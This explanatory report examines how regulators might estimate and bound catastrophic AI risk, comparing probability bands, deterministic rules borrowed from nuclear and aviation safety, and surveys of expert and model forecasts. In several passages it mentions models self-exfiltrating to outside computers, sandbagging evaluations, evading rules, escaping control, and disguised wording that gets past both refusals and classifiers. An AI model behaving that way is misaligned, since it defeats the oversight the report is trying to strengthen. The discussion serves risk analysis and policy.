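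The cutoffs would combine likelihood and severity. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Developers would place a system in a preliminary tier before training it, based on forecasts of its capabilities. They would check the placement during training, before release and whenever circumstances changed, such as when someone found a new way around the safeguards.

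Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to tiers. A regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier regardless of cost, which may be wiser while nobody knows much about how well they work. Or it could let a company choose any combination that brings the system down to an acceptable tier. That would reward companies for finding cheaper safeguards, but someone would have to measure each safeguard's effect in the same units as the risk.

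Some harms are hard to count in deaths or dollars. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues propose limits that pair a described scenario with a probability. One such limit, invented here for illustration, would require a chance below 0.1% a year that a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there for a week without its developer's knowledge. Setting this limit doesn't require agreement on how many deaths the escape would cause. But assessors still have to estimate its probability, and whoever sets the limit needs some idea of how bad the escape would be to justify choosing 0.1% over 10%.

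According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express a risk estimate as a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or a matrix of probability ranges in percent and damage ranges in euros. Only the last format lets a regulator compare two companies' estimates without first asking what each company meant by its words.

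### Words with ranges attached

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also use bands, but attach words to them. The British register does the same, with a likelihood of 5–25% labelled "high". The scales conflict. An 8% chance is "high" in the register but "very unlikely" on the other two scales, because the climate panel uses that phrase for anything below 10% and American intelligence agencies use it for 5–20%.

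The difference makes sense because emergency planners consider 8% high for a catastrophe within five years, while climate scientists and intelligence analysts use one scale for statements of every kind, including harmless ones. But an official who reads all three kinds of document needs to see the range beside the word, where Wintle and colleagues found it helps most.

These scales were not designed for very small probabilities. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a one-in-200 chance and a one-in-a-billion chance get the same label. That matters little for a rainfall forecast but a great deal for human extinction. Wisakanto and colleagues' bands go down in tenfold steps to one in 100 million. The next and last band begins at one in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion risk has no band.

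### Multiplying rough estimates

An order-of-magnitude estimate works like a band without fixed edges. The assessor gives a central figure and says how many times too high or too low it could be. This becomes difficult when the assessor has to multiply several rough figures.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessor expects 20 AI-assisted attacks a year, gives each a 1% chance of success and expects 500 deaths from each successful attack. The central estimate is 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 deaths a year. Suppose too that the uncertainty about each of the three inputs follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. Each input's true value then has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of its central estimate, and a 90% chance of being within a factor of 6.6.

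If the three errors are independent, their variances add. In powers of ten, the standard deviation of the product is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.866.

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which here is 1.425 powers of ten, or a factor of about 27. The assessor's estimate of 100 deaths a year therefore has a 90% range of about 4 to 2,700. Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together would give a factor of about 290 each way. That range would be too cautious, because three independent errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction.

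The average is far from the middle of this range. If the central estimate is ten times too low, the true figure is 900 deaths higher, but if it is ten times too high, the true figure is only 90 lower. The high possibilities therefore pull the average up. For a distribution of this shape,

mean ÷ median = e^(½ × (0.866 × ln 10)²) ≈ 7.3.

The expected toll is about 730 deaths a year, although there is an 84% chance that the true toll is lower. An assessor could honestly report "about 100", "about 730" or "between 4 and 2,700". Calculating expected harm requires the 730, but someone who wants a figure as likely to be too high as too low needs the 100. These two figures will usually fall in different bands on a scale with tenfold bands, so assessors have to say which one they used.

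The average also depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. They would not be if the assessor had underestimated what AI can do in general, because attacks would then be more frequent, more successful and deadlier than expected. If the three errors always moved together, their standard deviations would add up to 1.5 powers of ten. The 90% range would then be a factor of about 290 either way, and the mean would be about 39,000 deaths a year, or 390 times the median, which would still be 100.

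The calculation also indicates roughly how large a safety margin should be. Caputo and colleagues want a buffer below each cutoff, wider where measurement is worse and where the tier is more dangerous. With three independent errors of this size, a regulator would have to require a central estimate of no more than 1/27 of the limit to be 95% sure that the true figure was below it. A company with better evidence could satisfy the same regulator with a higher estimate, so companies would have an incentive to do research.

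An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk used the gap between averages to argue that most people who worry about AI overstate the danger. The essay drew on a survey of 42 readers of websites about AI risk, who each gave probabilities for six steps that would end with AI permanently taking control from humanity. The entrant picked one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, multiplied the six together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the headline figure was 1.6%.

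That headline figure was a geometric average, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same results was about 9.6%. Both figures mixed answers from different people, which matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about others. Keeping each person's answers together gave a geometric average of 2.3% and an ordinary average of 17.3%. The same small survey therefore produced four estimates, the highest more than ten times the lowest.

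The ordinary average is the right one for expected harm. The essay's recommendation to look at the whole distribution was sounder, because the distribution can show that the danger is probably small but possibly very large.

### When a band is enough

As with the ranges in the earlier break-even calculation, a band is good enough when the decision would be the same at both ends of it. For a matrix cell, this means checking the corners. Suppose the earlier cell, which ran from 10 to 10,000 expected deaths, refers to deaths per year. Wisakanto and colleagues' severity table puts one death at the same level as $10 million in damage. At that rate, removing the risk would be worth between $100 million and $100 billion a year. A safeguard that removed it for $50 million a year would be worth buying anywhere in the cell. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the assessor would only need to find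 out whether expected deaths were above or below 100 a year, not estimate them precisely.

This test partly addresses the complaint that the edges of bands are arbitrary. On the British register, a risk of 0.99% scores lower than one of 1.01%, while 1.01% and 4.9% score the same. The edges would be justified if they marked the points where the right response changes. Tiers come closest, because each has its own response. A national register has to serve many departments that make different decisions, and no single set of edges can suit them all. Buffers only move the edge. Caputo and colleagues accept that society has to choose the cutoffs but leave open how it should do so.

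A more serious objection from critics of probabilities is that a band needs evidence just as a single figure does, since "1% to 5%" rules out both 0.1% and 20%. A band may even make a guess harder to recognize, because readers who might challenge a bare 3% could take "1% to 5%" for a measurement with a known margin of error.

Fixed bands are especially open to this misreading because the assessor's form sets their width. A hunch about superintelligence can fall in a band as wide as the one for an estimate based on thousands of recorded cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this as a simplification that spares assessors from having to estimate their own uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the categories may influence the answers and that another team might not reproduce the results exactly. Six of the workbook's nine likelihood bands cover chances of 0.1% or less, which could pull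 estimates down, as asking for odds may have done in the public survey on extinction.

Assessors can show their uncertainty by marking every band they cannot rule out. For example, an assessor might think the chance of a disaster that kills 500 million people is anywhere from one in a million to 10%. They would mark five of the nine bands, and the conversion table would give levels 7 to 9. A regulator that requires safeguards from level 7 upward could act on that result, but one whose rules change at level 9 would have to ask for more evidence or decide which way to err.

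## The case for ruling disasters out instead of estimating their chance

A regulator that cannot tell which probability band a disaster belongs in can still require a company to show that its system prevents or withstands the disaster, however unlikely it is. This is called a deterministic requirement. A probabilistic requirement instead limits how often the disaster may happen, and the company must show that its estimate is below the limit. Regulators of reactors and aircraft use both kinds of requirement, and some researchers want both used for AI.

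### Pipe breaks and single failures

American reactor regulators start from a list of accidents, called design-basis accidents, that every plant must be able to handle. One is a break in a cooling-water pipe. Touzet and colleagues explain that the analyst must assume the pipe breaks while a safety system suffers its worst single failure, then show that emergency cooling still protects the core. The plant passes or fails, and nobody has to estimate how often pipes break. Plants also need several layers of protection, because the regulator does not let safety rest entirely on any one element of a plant's design, maintenance or operation, according to NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995).

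The NRC also has numerical benchmarks. A staff paper from NRC (1997) pairs the core-damage benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years with a benchmark of one large early release of radiation in 100,000. A plant exactly at both benchmarks would avoid a large early release in nine out of ten core-damage accidents. A plant has to pass the pipe-break test, but the benchmarks mainly guide the regulator's judgment, because NRC policy is to apply its safety goals to the industry in general and not to specific licensing decisions.

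Both kinds of requirement are binding in aviation. The rule for large aircraft in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that any catastrophic system failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. Its guidance puts this at less than one in a billion per flight hour (*AC 25.1309-1*). In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a failure exactly at this limit would have a 6% chance of ever happening. But the limit applies to each kind of failure separately. If 100 kinds of catastrophic failure were possible, each exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have six crashes on average.

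The ban on single failures protects passengers against mistakes in the probability calculation. Suppose an aircraft would crash if it lost both of its hydraulic systems, and each system fails once in 100,000 flight hours (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other system, the chance is about one in 10 million, a hundred times over the limit. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance, therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Designers must assume that a single failure will happen "regardless of its probability".

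### Five industries

The five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed mix fixed requirements and probability estimates in different ways.

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | What analysts estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Withstand listed accidents, such as a coolant pipe break | How often the core is damaged or radiation escapes |
| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Likelihood and severity of other hazards |
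| Finance | Survive a severe recession in a regulator's stress test | Chance of losing more than a set amount |
| Submarines | Keep the hull watertight and recover from flooding | Fire risk from new types of battery |
| Cybersecurity | Score known software flaws by severity | Expected losses in dollars |

Cybersecurity is the weakest example of ruling disasters out, because a severity score ranks flaws without requiring any system to withstand an attack. The US Navy's submarine safety program, which has the strictest rules, certifies a submarine only on evidence that others can verify, such as tests and records of materials. It excludes probability estimates because nobody can verify them.

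Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should also combine the two approaches. They argue that some AI harms would be so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that regulators should demand proof of safety for these. The survey supports combining the approaches better than it supports requiring zero probability. Reactor regulators accept some chance of core damage, and passing a test only shows that a plant can handle the listed accidents under the test's assumptions. In the submarine case, engineers turned to probabilities for lithium-ion batteries because the technology was new and had no record of verified evidence. Advanced AI is new in the same way, so the Navy's example could equally support using estimates until better evidence exists.

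### What an AI company would have to show

AI companies already apply fixed rules when they use capability thresholds. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for managing severe risks (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). In the simplest version, a model that reaches a threshold must have certain safeguards, regardless of the estimated chance of misuse. The company complies by showing either that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are in place.

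A rule modeled on aviation would require a company to assume that any one safeguard fails and show that the others still prevent the harm. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second AI model to block dangerous answers. If the same disguised wording can get past both, their joint failure would count as a single failure under the FAA's definition, and the company would need another safeguard that works differently.

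Red lines are outright prohibitions. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. Whether anyone can check compliance depends on what the red line forbids. Inspectors can look for landmines in a depot, and they could check whether an army has connected an AI system to its nuclear launch controls, but they could not confirm in advance that a model will never escape human control. A ban on superintelligence, like the one Sanders proposed, is easier to police than a ban on an outcome because it forbids companies to build something. But a company may not know that a model has the forbidden abilities until after training, so inspectors would need an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power used.

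A company can also argue that its model is unable to cause a particular harm, which can greatly simplify the assessment. In the hospital extortion example, the added harm depended on how many criminals tried. If the model gives them no help, the added harm is zero however many try, so nobody has to estimate the number. Touzet and colleagues describe a template for making this kind of argument about cyberattacks, which breaks the claim into scenarios with a specific attacker, method and target.

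The company would meet the requirement by showing that the model fails at tasks the harm depends on. But it usually can't test the harm itself, so it tests a substitute, such as a hacking exercise in place of an attack on a hospital. A model that fails the exercise might still succeed in the real attack. And even if a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a criminal who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

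Touzet and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to prove it unsafe, though even that may not work on a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. Arguments from inability would weaken once models became too capable to evaluate properly, and Touzet and colleagues suspect this will happen at about the same point that the possible harm becomes severe enough for regulators to want firm guarantees.

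### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow, including those that testers have not tried. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods for "guaranteed safe" AI. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. A company would comply by submitting a proof that others could check. Touzet and colleagues want researchers to pursue these methods urgently.

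A proof of this kind can still involve probabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes systems that meet their specification only with a guaranteed probability. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the specification can itself be an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The verifier would then prove that a system stayed within that limit. This would be much better than a forecaster's hunch, but the limit would hold in the real world only if the world model were accurate. If its builders had left out a way for the AI system to cause harm, the system could still be dangerous even if the proof had no errors.

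Some parts of an AI system are easier to verify than others. One approach is to extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a computer can check. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the analogy of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but can't write down how they recognize their own mother. Much of what makes AI models useful may be similarly hard to write down.

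Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested the wider idea in a program running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA originally hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against them. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then the program's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had canceled plans to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this, because leading models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the abilities he needed to arrive anyway. By May 2026 the program had moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, and Ammann, the new director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Cybersecurity became the first area of application.

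Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could block certain attacks whether a person or an AI system launched them, so nobody would have to prove anything about the attacker's AI model. It would help society withstand dangerous AI, which is a more modest aim than preventing AI from being dangerous but seems much more achievable.

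As AI takes over the search for proofs, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. Ammann expects people to focus on checking the specifications and assumptions, since a proof is worthless if those are wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of formal verification for AI agents, reports that ordinary language translated into formal rules usually has the correct form but often the wrong meaning, so an agent could provably obey a rule that nobody intended. According to the survey, no existing method is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

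### Systems without a blueprint

Touzet and colleagues want deterministic requirements for AI, but they also raise the strongest objection to them. Reactor engineers can choose a limited list of accidents because they designed the reactor and know the physics. Developers of general-purpose AI can't draw up a complete list, because people use the models in countless settings and new abilities appear unexpectedly. Models can also find ways around a rule while technically obeying it, and nobody can safely test the defenses by staging a real loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

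Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard methods of calculating risk also require analysts to identify failures in advance. The lack of a blueprint is therefore a reason to doubt both kinds of analysis equally.

It does suggest applying fixed requirements to the things around the model that people still design, such as its network connections, its access to money and the means of switching it off. A regulator could treat an escape attempt like a pipe break, without anyone needing to know whether the model is likely to try. The company would have to assume that its model tries to copy itself to outside computers and that one security measure fails, then show that the others still stop the copy from leaving.

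However, companies sell AI agents partly on how much the agents can access. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that monitoring an agent while it works is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in real products, but its guarantees cover only one step or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. A company that wanted firmer guarantees might have to give its agents less access, which would make them less useful.

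The aviation template for such rules also has a gap that is especially important for AI. The FAA's guidance defines outside events to include lightning, ice and bird strikes but not sabotage. Many AI disasters would involve someone trying to cause them, and possibly an AI model looking for weaknesses.

### What the list leaves out

Engineers often discover after an accident that their list of possible failures was incomplete. Traditional deterministic analysis was poorly suited to predicting the sequence of failures at Three Mile Island. Before that accident, American regulators had used probabilities only for special questions, such as a site's exposure to floods or nearby aircraft. Two major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of probability analysis, which can include several failures at once and failures with a common cause. Similarly, FAA regulations did not prevent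 the agency from certifying an aircraft with a hidden fault that could cause a catastrophe when combined with a second one. The FAA closed that gap with a rule in 2024, after accidents and other incidents in service. Waiting for accidents to complete the list would be too dangerous for frontier AI, which might cause human extinction.

Layers of protection help because a barrier can stop an accident nobody foresaw. A containment building holds in radiation no matter what caused the leak. But an AI that escapes by a route nobody considered might bypass every layer.

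A list can also lead companies to spend money in the wrong place. Suppose a regulator lists an accident that has a one-in-10-million chance per year of killing 100,000 people, and omits one that has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of killing 10,000. The listed accident causes 0.01 expected deaths a year and the omitted one causes 10. A company could comply fully by spending its whole safety budget on the first, while ignoring a risk 1,000 times larger. The NRC uses probability analysis to catch such mistakes. The analysis can support adding requirements where the danger is greatest and removing old ones that achieve little.

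Supporters of fixed rules can reply that this comparison needs figures, and no one has defensible figures for the worst AI risks. A regulator can enforce a rule without them. An inspector can switch off one safeguard and see whether the next one works, but can't observe a one-in-a-billion chance. The NRC describes layered defense as a way of "applying deterministic principles to account for uncertainties", so uncertainty about the probability is a reason to have the rule.

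This reply is persuasive when the rule imposes a small burden, like a requirement for a second security barrier, but less so when the burden is large. An official could enforce a halt to advanced AI without estimating the risk, but would still have to justify the halt, as Narayanan and Kapoor demand.

Regulators also use probability to decide which disasters companies must guard against. The NRC acknowledges that its deterministic approach contains "implied elements of probability". It left the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel off its list of design-basis accidents because it considered a rupture too improbable. The FAA requires aircraft to survive any combination of flight-control failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable, with separate rules for jammed controls. An AI regulator would also have to choose which disasters to include, since no company could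 prepare for every imaginable one.

Choosing which events to list takes less precision than estimating their risk, because the regulator only has to decide whether each one is likely enough and bad enough to include. For loss of control, though, people may disagree even about that. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would certainly list it, while someone who puts it at one in a billion might not. Calling an event "not credible" is still a probability estimate, even without a number, and critics could challenge it more easily if the regulator published its cutoff and its reasons for leaving events out.

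## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe carry information

A regulator deciding whether loss of control belongs on its list of risks could consult existing estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Since 2022, researchers have collected estimates from AI scientists, risk specialists, successful forecasters and, most recently, AI models. Estimates published in 2026 for the period to 2030 range from 0.3% to more than 20%. Much of that range arises because the groups were estimating different events, so the regulator needs to check how each group defined the event before comparing their numbers.

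### The tournament and its first results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other global dangers, and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They argued about their estimates for months and could earn money by persuading others.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question with the same deadline, so the eightfold gap came from differences between the forecasters. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of them gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The organizers found that few participants changed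 their minds.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptical group 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The gap is large partly because the institute looked for people who disagreed. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that the institute traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. New evidence about AI may therefore do little to settle them.

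By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction.

This was a weak test because, with only 38 questions, luck could have hidden real differences in skill. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would predict human survival every year, so it would be right every year before an extinction but could not forecast one.

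On AI itself, the experts did better than the superforecasters. The institute looked at results on three AI benchmarks and AI's first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress don't show that their 3% for extinction deserves more trust too. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which turned out to be right for AI. Someone who correctly predicts how capable AI becomes could also still be wrong about how likely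 it is to kill everyone.

### From AI researchers to AI models

In the fall of 2023, a much larger survey asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate the probability that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, so a journalist could truthfully report the researchers' average as either 5% or 16%.

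Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond to the survey. Its organizer argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. But even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers in the December 2024 edition gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

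Researchers published several more sets of estimates in 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

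The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In September it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. AIRO runs weekly, and each model does its own web research (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). In November Kauk put the exact question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models without web access.

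The table gives medians, except for the Delphi study, which reports means.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Delphi study, 272 specialists | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
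| Institute's panel, AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO, four AI models | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| Kauk, 241 language models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

Combining the Delphi study's 18 figures would not give a reliable probability of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are probably correlated and that they never asked for the joint probability.

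### What the definitions explain

The widest gap for 2030 is between the Delphi study's 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and the panel's 0.3%, for the death of a tenth of humanity. Much of the gap comes from the size of the harm being forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The panel's median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), roughly 50 times the panel's 0.3%.

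The size of the disaster can't fully explain the difference, though. Both studies use the same $100 billion threshold, but the death threshold is 50 for the panel and a million for the Delphi study. On deaths and money alone, the panel's figure should therefore be higher, but it was 16%, while the Delphi participants gave 21.5% to a single kind of risk.

Part of the remaining gap may come from intangible harms, because the Delphi study also counted outcomes such as a worldwide collapse of democracy as catastrophic. Participants may also have added up five years of losses instead of imagining one event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the panel expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. At that pace the total passes $100 billion before 2030, so a participant who attributed most of those losses to AI could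 count ordinary fraud as a catastrophe.

The form of the question probably affects the answers too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might divide the 100 points equally among the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. When participants considered a scenario in which companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, perhaps because people tend to leave a few points at every level. The study's means are also sensitive to a few very high answers, as is the 16.2% mean in the survey of AI researchers.

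Selection could also affect the forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors matters.

The thresholds also differ widely in how much financial loss they treat as equivalent to one death. The Delphi study sets a million deaths and $100 billion at the same level, or $100,000 per death. The panel's smaller disaster implies $2 billion per death, and one of AIRO's thresholds, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, implies $2.2 million. These are cutoffs rather than valuations of human life, but they affect which kind of harm an estimate mostly reflects. Under the Delphi definition, financial losses will usually reach the threshold long before deaths do. Axios' *These 5 AI risks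 have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nonetheless described the one-in-five figure in terms of deaths, as a danger that "could kill millions".

The panel's estimate also rises about seventeenfold when the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100. The survey of AI researchers and Kauk's study set no deadline, so their 5% and 10% cover the entire future, and the risk before 2030 could still be very low. Both figures also include permanent disempowerment, in which humanity could lose control of its future without a tenth of the population dying.

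Estimates also depend on expected AI progress. If AI remains a capable assistant, the panel's median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimate is 5%.

Forecasts differ much less when they cover nearly the same event and deadline. AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the panel's 2%, while the gap between the Delphi study and the panel is roughly 70-fold. These are gaps between medians, and individual forecasters still disagree far more.

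Even professional forecasters can mix up definitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the LEAP panel's figures with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei, who had not mentioned extinction. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also had to revise its first report on the panel because it had misinterpreted a question that asked participants to predict other people's judgments. Changes in wording had already moved the public's median estimate of extinction by about six orders of magnitude. Experts may be less sensitive to wording, but the studies in the table did not test alternative wordings on their participants.

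### When agreement is evidence

The language models in Kauk's study agreed with one another much more closely than the AI researchers did. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the models reached these answers independently. The survey question and its published answers may have been in their training data, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce an average of what people have written, modified by the training developers use to shape the models' behavior.

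A standard formula shows how little a large number of similar answers can be worth. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, then averaging n models is as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the result is 241 ÷ 121, or about two. With a correlation of 0.1 it is still only about ten.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This finding is harder to explain as an echo. The more expensive models may understand the danger better, but they may also have absorbed more of what worried people have written, or their developers may have trained them differently. Kauk's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

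AIRO's models could look up the panel's figures, but their median for 2050 was three times the panel's, so they evidently did not just copy it. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a spread that the institute's single median does not show.

Combining people's forecasts works well on many ordinary questions. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because individual errors partly canceled out. But shared errors do not cancel, and superforecasters, AI experts and the public have shared a large one about AI. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that all three groups had expected AI to improve too slowly, with superforecasters furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. A shared mistake about how fast AI improves could easily carry over into estimates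 of catastrophe.

### Good forecasters outside their range

The Forecasting Research Institute cites AI models' forecasting skill as a reason to take AIRO seriously. It runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November, AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

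Those questions differ from questions about extinction in their deadlines, and also because some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, whose prices the forecasters see. A forecaster who copies a good price will score well. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's results, supports its concern. The analysis found that none of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price they received. Questions about human extinction have no such price, and the nearest substitutes are the published polls.

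Alexander thinks the main task now is to find out how quickly AI forecasters' skill declines as the questions become less traditional. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Officials need conditional forecasts to judge how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. AI models have probably improved on such questions since, but Alexander's contacts at the institute thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

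Forecasters have also done poorly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern Todd describes.

A good record of predicting technical progress in AI is little evidence of skill at predicting politics, which also affects the chance of a catastrophe because governments might restrict dangerous AI in time. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions largely held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

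The estimates of catastrophe show what different groups believe and which assumptions change their minds. The evidence above doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low, and no track record yet gives an outsider a good reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

### Smaller harms as a test

Harford hoped that AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, which cover epidemics, cyber incidents and cases of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, might reveal something about larger ones. A forecaster who proved accurate about harms of several sizes would have earned some trust in their predictions of larger harms.

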